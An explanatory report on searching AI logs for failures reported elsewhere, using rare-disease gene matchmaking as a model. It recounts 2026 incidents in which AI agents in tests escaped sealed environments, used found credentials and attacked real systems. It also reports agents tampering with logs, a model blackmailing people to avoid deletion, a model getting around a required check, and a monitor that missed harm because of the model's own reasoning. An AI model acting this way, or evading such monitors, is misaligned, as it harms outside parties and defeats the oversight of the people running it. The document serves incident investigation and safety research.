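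| Failures with an identical tool version or error code | Private set intersection with signed codes | Misses slightly different entries |
| Similar failures that engineers described in different words | Fuzzy private set intersection, or an intermediary if there are few records | Loses detail, and is untested on AI failures |
| A known failure with hundreds of cases | Counts with differential privacy | Shows a trend but can't connect two companies |
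| An unknown but widespread pattern in conversations | Clio or Urania | Removes small clusters |
| A single severe case in one company's logs | Search by a few authorized staff, with no minimum size | Staff may see private conversations |

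## Searching your own logs for a failure reported elsewhere

Private matching fails if the company with the false pothole report is the only one that has noticed anything. One-sided matching avoids this problem, because the other companies search their raw logs for the behavior that company describes. They can search without telling anyone, and they only have to decide what to disclose if they find something.

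Geneticists have tested this kind of search on patients' DNA. In the summer of 2026, one company's disclosure prompted several AI organizations to search records of their models' behavior in a similar way.

### 130 queries and one diagnosis

*One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* describes a tool, built for the Canadian research program Care4Rare, that finds patients whose laboratories overlooked the gene responsible. A researcher enters a gene, and the portal lists the rare variants in that gene for everyone in the database and each person's recorded symptoms. In 2022 the database covered 1,351 patients and 1,152 relatives without the disease. Only 618 of the patients had a suspected or confirmed gene on file, so a two-sided search by gene would have missed the other 733.

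For the first test, the researchers chose 130 links between genes and diseases added to a standard catalog between November 2021 and August 2022, generally after the patients' last analysis. For the second, they took 178 candidate genes from Care4Rare's own patients and looked for further cases in a database that had grown to 4,063 people. The table counts *variant occurrences*, each being one variant in one person.

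| Stage | Newly reported disease links | Candidate genes |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 12,872 | 20,308 |
| Left after filters on the portal's own data | 305 | 604 |
| Left after comparing symptoms | 57 | About 54 |
| Left after checking outside data | 31 | 18 |

The first filters removed variants that probably don't affect the protein, variants that also occur in a reference database of people without severe childhood disease, and variants that don't fit the disease's pattern of inheritance. A variant is also unlikely to be the cause if a healthy relative, such as the patient's mother, has it in the same number of copies. In the first test, comparing patients with their healthy relatives removed 78% of the occurrences left by the earlier filters.

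A genetic counselor then compared symptoms by hand, making 305 comparisons for 130 queries. Outside data, such as clinical notes and relatives' DNA, ruled out almost half of the remainder. Of the 31 occurrences that remained, one has led to a diagnosis so far. That patient had a variant in POLR3B, a gene that other scientists linked to a nerve disease six months after the patient's last analysis. One diagnosis is a low yield, but these patients had already had at least one full analysis without an answer.

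The researchers also checked whether their filters would discard real cases. They searched for 140 genes in which they already knew of a patient with a strong candidate variant, and the filters kept 124 of those variants (89%). Of the 16 lost, nine also occurred in at least one person in the reference database, and six lay in stretches of DNA that the software classified as harmless. The last was in a relative recorded as unaffected, whose status was unclear on review. The researchers kept the strict filter. A looser one would have recovered the nine but quadrupled the number of occurrences whose symptoms the counselor had to compare.

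The Undiagnosed Diseases Network uses a simpler method, publishing web pages that describe patients' symptoms and sometimes a suspected gene, with the patients' permission. Any doctor or family can read the pages and write in, without belonging to a network or having submitted a case. This depends on the right person finding the page. The parents of the boy with the PI4KA variants built their own website and got no replies. A company could publish a description of an AI failure in the same way, and other companies could use software to check it against millions of records.

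### How one disclosure led to the next

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity by its models during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the models' files on July 20. The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same event. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the same outside account appeared in both investigations.

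OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and in four of those Claude had attacked the same organization. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

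All three incidents had occurred in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic notified the firm on July 27. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm reviewed all its relevant logs after working with one customer on the problem, and found that a few other customers' models had done the same thing. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, according to OpenAI's August 4 announcement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI learned of another incident involving its own models eight days after disclosing one, apparently because its disclosure had prompted a competitor to search.

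Anthropic published its findings on July 30. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered Meta's case a week later, and Google disclosed its own case about seven weeks after Anthropic published.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident without a tip, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the results on August 4 and said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

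OpenAI meanwhile widened its own search. On July 28 it reported a small number of other cases in which its models had used credentials they found exposed online. By late August it had improved its AI monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior and used them to search millions of recorded runs from training and testing. The company also found that it had missed an early warning, because two groups in the same company can each hold part of the evidence without connecting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen related activity in late May, including forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

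### The fourth incident

In August, Anthropic found a set of test transcripts that its July search had missed. It was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate the incidents. Claude also had internet access in these tests, and one of the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, from training environments, and from agents working under other agents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

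These searches produced very different rates.

| Search | Runs or transcripts | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, August and September | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Irregular gives only an upper limit, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

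The rate of 1 in 69 million is a poor measure of how Claude behaves, because many of the transcripts in the second search probably came from runs that could not reach a real outside system and so could not have produced the failure. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access and set them a very hard task, which some runs wrongly presented as impossible to solve within the rules. To estimate its own risk, another evaluator would need to know how many runs could have produced the failure and how many did.

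### Writing a failure signature

A *failure signature* is a description of a failure that another organization can use to search its own logs. Nobody published an explicit one in July 2026, so Anthropic had to derive its own from OpenAI's announcement. It chose a broad one: a model reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

That choice mattered because the incidents had different immediate causes. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while the Claude models had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. If Anthropic had searched only for the flaw, it would have found nothing. The broad signature found incidents that are useful to know about, but their similarity to OpenAI's doesn't make them the same failure.

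A signature can also be too narrow because it assumes too much about the setting. AISI had allowed internet access, so a search for *unexpected* access would have missed all ten of its runs. A search for actions against systems outside the exercise would have covered both cases.

For the pothole report, a signature might look like this:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Agent sent a form to a public website during an exercise |
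| Traces in the logs | A browser action that submits data; an outside web address; a task that describes practice or testing |
| Optional clue | A "save draft" button failed within the previous ten steps |
| Exclusions | Forms on the company's own test sites; tasks that asked for a real submission |
| Logs required | Browser actions, error messages and task instructions |
| Test examples | Three artificial transcripts that should match and three that should not |

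The failed button should be optional in the search, because it is only the engineer's guess about the cause. A company that required it would miss every case with a different trigger. The company can also check how often the button fails in ordinary runs that end well, which serve as a comparison group, like the healthy relatives in the Canadian database. If 1 run in 20 includes a failed "save draft" and the agents nearly always handle it correctly, the button is a weaker clue than it seemed.

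Test examples let a company check its search before it has found a case of its own. They can be artificial, so the company that publishes the signature does not have to reveal a confidential transcript. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, and other developers can run their own monitors on the transcript. Anthropic had withheld the other transcripts in July, however, to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked.

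### A cheap filter and an expensive reader

Few companies can afford to have a capable model read every log, so a search usually needs a cheap first stage. Anthropic's first stage passed 1.9% of transcripts to Claude, and the Canadian portal's filters passed 2.4% of variant occurrences to the genetic counselor.

The filter limits false alarms as well as cost. If the model that reads the transcripts wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, people will have to check about 9,200 false alarms from the 9.2 million transcripts that pass the filter. Without the filter, they would have to check 481,000.

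The filter has to keep doubtful runs, though, because nobody will look again at what it discards. It should also rely on what is in the logs instead of what people believed about the run. Anthropic's July search covered transcripts in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet. In the incidents it was looking for, people had been wrong about whether Claude had that access. The later scan searched the transcripts for network addresses, so it could find internet access that nobody knew about. The pothole signature has the same weakness as the July search if it relies on a label that marks a run as a test. Someone may have forgotten to set the label, just as someone had marked a relative with an unclear condition as unaffected.

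In the second stage, the reader has to go through long transcripts to the end. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Irregular found that models usually went wrong late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps. A company that saved money by giving the reader only the first part of each transcript, or a short summary, could easily miss the failure.

Cybersecurity tests are particularly hard to search because the models are supposed to attack things. According to Irregular, most existing monitoring tools also flag the permitted attacks, so whoever reads the logs needs to know what each exercise allowed. A search for the pothole failure would be easier in this respect, because an agent practicing on forms has few good reasons to send one to a city government.

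People still need to check the results that remain. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long transcript, decide what to examine closely, and compare their interpretation with the original text.

### Testing the search on known cases

A search may find nothing because it doesn't work, so a company should first test it on known cases, as the Canadian researchers did with their 140 genes.

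Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents from July. One, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the three, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

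However, removing the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model hadn't written in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Searching each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, could have caught both failures.

A tool's success can vary just as much between cases that seem to be the same failure. Anthropic also tested a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding agent. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those by the research model, perhaps because the research model's run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. A company that tested its search only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have been far too confident in that search.

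The large scan found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to show much. If a search has probability r of finding each incident, and the incidents are independent, it will find all four with probability r⁴. At r = 0.47, a search would miss slightly more than half of all incidents but still pass this test about 5% of the time. The test was also easier than a real search, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the scan. By comparison, a result of 124 out of 140 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 93%.

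Random checks of the discarded logs don't help much when failures are this rare. Anthropic's first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts. If someone read 10,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 3 incidents per 10,000 transcripts, which still allows for about 140,000 missed incidents. A better test is to plant artificial cases in the logs, with different models, tools and wording, and count how many the search finds. Someone who didn't design the search should write these cases.

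### The logs outside the search

Planted cases can measure how well a search works on the logs it covers, but they reveal nothing about the logs it leaves out. The share of real cases that a company finds is roughly

share found = c × f × r,

where c is the share of cases that lie in the logs it searches, f is the share of those that pass the filter, and r is the share of those that the reader recognizes. Suppose that c is 75%, f is 95% and r is 90%. The company will find 64% of its cases. A much better reader, with an r of 99%, raises this to 71%. Including the missing logs raises it to 86%, even with the old reader.

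Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents that the company now knows about. It could not have found the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that the search never examined. That set contained one of the seven runs and came to light only because METR needed the transcripts. The second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first but added no new incident, because Anthropic had already found the fourth.

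The large scan was still worthwhile because it is now much less likely that Anthropic's training and test records contain another incident as serious as the four. The scan was useful because it added new kinds of logs. Hundreds of millions more transcripts from environments already known to be sealed would have added almost nothing.

A company that reports the result of a search should therefore also report which logs it did not search. For the pothole failure, it might write: "We searched all runs with browser tool B from March to August. We did not search runs for customers with zero data retention, deleted runs from before March, or runs with other browser tools." Another company could then see that a clean result is not evidence about its own agents, which use browser tool C.

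The statement should also give the severity below which the company didn't report its findings. Anthropic's model sent the false homicide tip in July, but the company noticed it only after publishing the results of the large scan. Either the transcript was not among the 481 million, or the scan didn't treat a false tip as comparable to breaking into a company's systems. An engineer trying to match the pothole report would have needed to know which explanation was correct.

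## Checking whether a match is real

If a company searches its logs for another organization's failure and finds something similar, it has only a candidate match. The two records may have different causes, or they may describe the same event. Geneticists have followed up well over a thousand candidate matches between patients, and most did not lead to a confirmed match.

### How many gene matches hold up

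Care4Rare Canada, which submitted the case of the twelve-year-old girl with the EXTL3 mutation, tracked its matches for two years. It submitted 194 candidate genes and received 1,514 matches, almost eight per gene, according to *Outcome of over 1500 matches through the Matchmaker Exchange for rare disease*. Of those genes, 29 (about 15%) led to a collaboration with another group.

*Leaving no patient behind!*, a later review by van Karnebeek, O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues (2024), also gives a figure of about 15%, but for the share of *matches* in Matchmaker Exchange that succeed, judging by follow-up emails. At that rate, Care4Rare would have had 227 successful matches. If each of its 29 collaborations came from a single match, fewer than 2% of its matches were useful. The true share is probably higher, because one gene can connect several groups, as EXTL3 did. The figure per match is the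 better one for planning an AI network's staff, since each match takes somebody's time. For the 82% of Care4Rare's matches that were with GeneMatcher, the researchers had to email the other side to learn about symptoms or inheritance.

The Baylor-Hopkins Center for Mendelian Genomics, a US research project, had similar results. Wohler and colleagues followed up 413 of its candidate genes, of which 345 had matched. For 33 of those 345 (10%), the two patients had similar features. For another 65 (19%), the features partly overlapped, and the researchers were still investigating. For the remaining 247, the patients did not usefully resemble each other.

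When the features were similar, the match usually led to a publication, as it did for 30 of 33 genes. An AI network could likewise compare records and logs before it spends money on rerunning models. It would have to work faster than GeneMatcher, though, because many AI models don't stay in service much longer than a year. Of the 302 genes that researchers had published through GeneMatcher collaborations by June 2020, 73% had been in the database for more than a year before publication.

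### Why matched cases turn out to be unrelated

Wohler and colleagues also recorded why matches failed. Each reason has a counterpart in AI.

| Why the medical match failed | Count | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The patients had different patterns of inheritance | 392 | Both records name one tool, but it broke in one case and worked properly in the other |
| Many unrelated patients had variants in the gene | 163 | Both records name a model or tool that appears in hundreds of others |
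| The variant was a false reading | 10 | A monitor raised a false alarm, or an engineer entered the wrong version |
| Both records described the same patient | 3 | A developer and a deployer both filed one event |
| The variant didn't follow the disease through one of the families | 2 | The suspected trigger is just as common in runs that end well |

The figure of 392 is larger than the number of matched genes, so it seems to count individual matches. The 163 are genes.

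Inheritance matters because damage to one copy of a gene can cause no disease, or a different disease from damage to both copies. The AI equivalent is to check what the shared tool did in each case, as well as whether it was present.

A gene that many unrelated researchers have entered can still be a real cause of disease. Of 163 such genes, 21 were published as disease genes within seven years. A network should therefore set these matches aside instead of deleting them, and review them when more specific evidence arrives.

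Judging by the public incident databases, duplicates are probably a bigger problem for AI than the three in the table suggest. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 and reports the company's response as news, but the incidents it describes are the ones Anthropic had disclosed on July 30.

### From a candidate match to a confirmed one

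Suppose a second company finds the pothole report, in which an agent sent a real web form during an exercise after a "save draft" button failed. The second company's agent runs on a different model, N, and it also sent a real form just after a button failed. The two companies could check the match in five steps:

1. **Rule out duplicates.** They compare times, accounts and the websites that received the forms.
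2. **Compare the logs.** They line up the last steps before each failure and look for differences as well as similarities. If model N's instructions had told it to send the form, the match ends here.
3. **Rerun the scenario on both models.** Each company rebuilds the page with the broken button and runs its own model, then the other company's.
4. **Change one suspected cause at a time.** They repair the button and leave everything else alone, then break it again and change the instructions.
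5. **Record the failure rate and its uncertainty.** They report the number of runs as well as the percentage.

The results might look like this, with 200 runs in each cell:

| Scenario | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Button fails | 40 failures (20%) | 30 failures (15%) |
| Button works | 1 failure (0.5%) | 2 failures (1%) |
| Button fails, and the instructions forbid sending forms | 3 failures (1.5%) | 28 failures (14%) |

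For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Breaking the button adds between 14 and 25 percentage points to model M's failure rate and between 9 and 19 to model N's, so the companies can confirm that the broken button is a shared cause. But a clear instruction nearly eliminates the failure in model M and does almost nothing for model N, so the models must differ in some other way that matters. When companies confirm a match, they should record which cause the cases share, because the first company's remedy would not help the second.

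Similar behavior can also have different motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knows it is violating the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realizing it. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied a model that blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. These ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behavior is innocent.

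Changing the amount of a suspected cause is more convincing than removing it. The essay describes a coding model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that got around a required check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors the check had found. The researchers suspected it was avoiding work. If so, it would cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. As they reduced the number of errors, the cheating declined smoothly. If two companies found the same curve in both their models, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than two matching transcripts.

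### What reruns can and cannot settle

An engineer with a saved model can rerun a failure thousands of times in a week, but a geneticist can't produce another patient with the same variant. After the Dutch and German groups both settled on EXTL3, they still needed more families and had to build what GA4GH calls "a strong functional case" for the gene.

This works best if the trigger is known. The agent in the pothole report failed once in 2,300 runs. Suppose the button breaks in 1 run in 460, and the agent then sends the form one time in five. The overall rate is the product:

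P(failure) = P(trigger) × P(failure after the trigger) = 1/460 × 1/5 = 1/2,300.

An engineer who reran the ordinary exercise would need about 6,900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. If each run started with the broken button, 14 runs would be enough.

If the engineer doesn't know the trigger, it is hard to plan how many reruns to do, because one failure in 2,300 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 90,000. The engineer can find out which parts of the context matter by restarting the model from different points in the saved transcript and deleting one part each time. This requires a good record, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the full message history and copies of the files. If the agent used a live website, a language model may have to imitate the site's replies, and the agent may notice the imitation.

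If the developer has withdrawn the model, the engineer can only test related models. If a newer version passes, the company learns whether it still has a problem, but little about whether the two old cases shared a cause.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's four incidents show how much an explanation can change during an investigation. Claude models working on hacking exercises had reached real systems through an internet connection that should have been closed. In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents were mainly operational failures. The models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company concluded that this belief had led them to attack real systems.

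By the end of August, Anthropic also suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness. It still thought the exercises had contributed, because in them Claude was told it had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It regretted making such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had said.

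If a company had matched its case in July to Anthropic's because both models "believed they were in a simulation", it would have had to reopen the match within about six weeks. A case record should therefore date every explanation and keep the old ones.

Anthropic tested the July explanation by showing fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the rest. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. Both models could recognize evidence of a real system, but they interpreted it differently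 during a task.

### Different changes stopped different models

Anthropic also *resampled* the transcripts. It restarted each model from a chosen point, changed what the model saw there, and counted how often the model continued. The table compares the four incidents.

| Model | How it described the outside systems | What stopped it | What made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the system was live (original action fell to 0%) | Strong hints that the system was real |
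| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | Words placed in its reasoning saying that the system was real (stopped in 100% of reruns) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note prohibiting access (69% to 0%) | Evidence that the company was real (69% to 67%) |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested | – |

At one decision point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the system might be real in about 11% of reruns, and stronger hints raised that to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the stronger hints. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real and assumed it had permission to attack, so the same evidence couldn't have changed its decision. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but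 a fault in Anthropic's software kept the task running.

These models would look very similar in a database that recorded only the behavior and the environment. But the best remedy for Opus 4.7 seems to be a clear statement of what it is allowed to attack, while the early Opus 4.6 mainly needed a working way to quit.

The three models that Anthropic studied in depth (Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model) shared one weakness. A reminder of the task's limits became less effective as the model took more turns. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. An engineer at another company could test for this weakness without knowing anything about Claude's training.

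The reruns also showed how much luck can affect a single transcript. The research model had recognized a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 120 actions about half the time. If its decisions depended strongly on one another, it might never stop. So two companies may have recorded the same failure even if one's agent stopped and the other's didn't.

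### Replicating the incidents

Resampling begins in the middle of a run, after the model may already have started to misbehave. Anthropic therefore built new exercises that used a simulated internet and could not be solved within the rules. The table shows how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person. The intervals assume 150 runs per model.

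| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 75% to 87% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26% to 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 24% to 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 16% to 29% |

Mythos 5 clearly did worse than the others, while the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. These figures don't estimate how often the models misbehave in real use, because the software that ran the exercises was designed to provoke them, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such impossible tasks occur elsewhere.

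The simulation also changed the thing Anthropic wanted to study. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it had said that something was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. This time it was right that something was fake, so a copy of an incident can reproduce the behavior without the error behind it.

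The ranking of the models also depended on the scenario. When Anthropic gave them coding tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the hacking exercise, Sonnet 4.6 had caused severe harm in only 27% of runs, less often than Opus 5. The contrast was even sharper when transcripts were exchanged. Opus 5 never went ahead when restarted at the decisive point in Mythos 5's transcript, but it almost always did when restarted in the research model's. Two companies that tried each other's models in only one scenario could therefore confirm or reject a match by accident.

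### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training, but it found that it had removed some exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. It had worried that these exercises made Mythos 5 lazy. Anthropic later trained another version from the same intermediate point with more such exercises, and scored both versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

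Another suspected cause was training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a variant trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the one at OpenAI, whose models were trained differently.

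Only a developer can do experiments like these. A deployer can show that two failures share a broken tool, but if the common cause is in the model's training, the deployer will have to persuade the developer to investigate.

### How far to trust a model's explanation

The easiest way to investigate a failure is to ask the model why it acted as it did. Anthropic inserted such questions at different points in the transcripts, and the answers varied with the wording, the timing and the supposed audience.

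In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not cover them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm 13% of the time, or 27% if the question promised that nobody overseeing the run would see the answer. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

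The timing of the question had the largest effect. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. When it later carried out the plan, the figure was close to zero, so an engineer who asked only once could have reported either result.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools detected a signal that the environment was real. But the tools can produce false descriptions, and the company considers the results inconclusive. It has more confidence in comparisons between experimental conditions than in any single percentage, partly because language models graded most of the answers and its staff couldn't check them all.

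A shared explanation is weak evidence of a match, because two agents that give the same reason for a failure may only have learned to make the same excuse.

### Four incidents from one test provider

All four incidents came from Irregular's exercises and the same kind of mistake with internet access, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence about whether Irregular's test environment was faulty. The incident count also doesn't show that Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs.

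Statisticians adjust for such clustering with a correlation, ρ, that runs from 0 for independent cases to 1 for cases that add nothing to one another. The effective number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With four incidents and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 1.6. More incidents from the same source would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

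Irregular argues that its various customers' disclosures reflect one underlying issue from a single scenario, which reveals nothing notable about any particular model. It says the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable argument about the models' skill, but the resampling suggests that they differed in what would have made them stop. Irregular's explanation also mainly covers the exercise with the shared name, and Anthropic's other incidents happened in different ways.

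A better test is whether the failure recurs with the same model in other environments, or with other models in the same environment. Both the model and the environment seem to matter. OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website in Irregular's faulty environment, so the problem wasn't limited to Claude. But Mythos 5 also exceeded its limits in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which had a different design and deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 unauthorized actions in those tests. The institute acknowledged that it hadn't told the models how they could use the internet, which may have contributed to these actions.

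Even those cases weren't fully independent. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company's system, and Anthropic thinks other AI agents had created them. One agent's failure can make another agent's failure easier, so engineers checking a match should ask whether either case could have influenced the other.

### Letting outsiders check the evidence

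Two companies may be unwilling to show each other their transcripts, but an outside investigator could read both sets. There are some precedents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR confidential information for a report in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In July, METR proposed which questions outside investigations of such incidents should answer and what access they might need.

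How much an investigator can confirm depends on the terms of access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face incident. Except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI had set the period to investigate as July 7 to 13. OpenAI later said that one of its teams had seen related activity in late May. An investigator looking for a match would need the right to search outside the agreed dates, which METR has in its agreement with Anthropic. That agreement also lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

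Greenblatt also reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. Because they shared the board, their actions can't count as 1,200 independent failures. Agents had also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt, so an investigator should compare the logs an agent could access with logs it couldn't, such as the model provider's own records.

Other reviews have had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the pace of research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published its main conclusions anyway, with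 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An investigator confirming a match could do the same, so that a third company with a similar failure would know which of the five steps it could check for itself.

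## Who would run the exchange and why organizations would report to it

Nobody can confirm a match unless two organizations have each admitted to a failure. A doctor who submits a patient's case to Matchmaker Exchange may get a diagnosis and a publication, and no one blames the doctor for the patient's genetic condition. A company that submits an AI failure is more like a surgeon who reports leaving a sponge inside a patient, because it is usually reporting a fault in its own product or a mistake by its own staff.

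### What a company gains and what it risks

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the same facts could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Joining an exchange would also be a voluntary commitment, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check them against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

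The gains from reporting are real but less certain. A company that reports a failure may find the cause sooner, or learn that the fault is in a tool it bought, which the vendor will then have to fix. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists insurance pricing as one use of incident reports, so an insurer might offer members a discount. Engineers who solve a case together could also publish it, as geneticists do.

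These gains are uneven. Suppose a large developer can expect to notice eight cases of some failure in a year, and each of four small deployers can expect to notice half a case. The developer can expect 32 pairs among its own cases, and pooling adds 16 pairs between its cases and the deployers'. A deployer can expect an eighth of a pair alone, but 4.75 pairs between its cases and those of other members. The developer already has plenty to investigate, so it has the least reason to join, even though every other member needs its records. The exceptions are failures too rare for even a large developer to see twice, and failures with a cause outside the company, such as a test provider's misconfigured environment.

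### Is it enough to let only contributors search?

Matchmaker Exchange requires users to submit a case before they search. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, applies a looser version of this rule in its AI Incident Sharing program, which opened in October 2024. Anyone can report an incident, and MITRE considers organizations that do so for membership. Members receive anonymized data about other cases. Only members see the data, so outsiders can't judge how much members use it.

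Such a rule keeps out companies that only want to read about their rivals' failures, but it gives a large developer that doesn't need to search no reason to report. A company could also easily satisfy the rule by filing 50 formatting errors while leaving out the agent that disabled its own monitoring, and nobody outside the company could tell. A member could also use another company's failure signature to find the same failure in its own logs, then fix it without reporting it.

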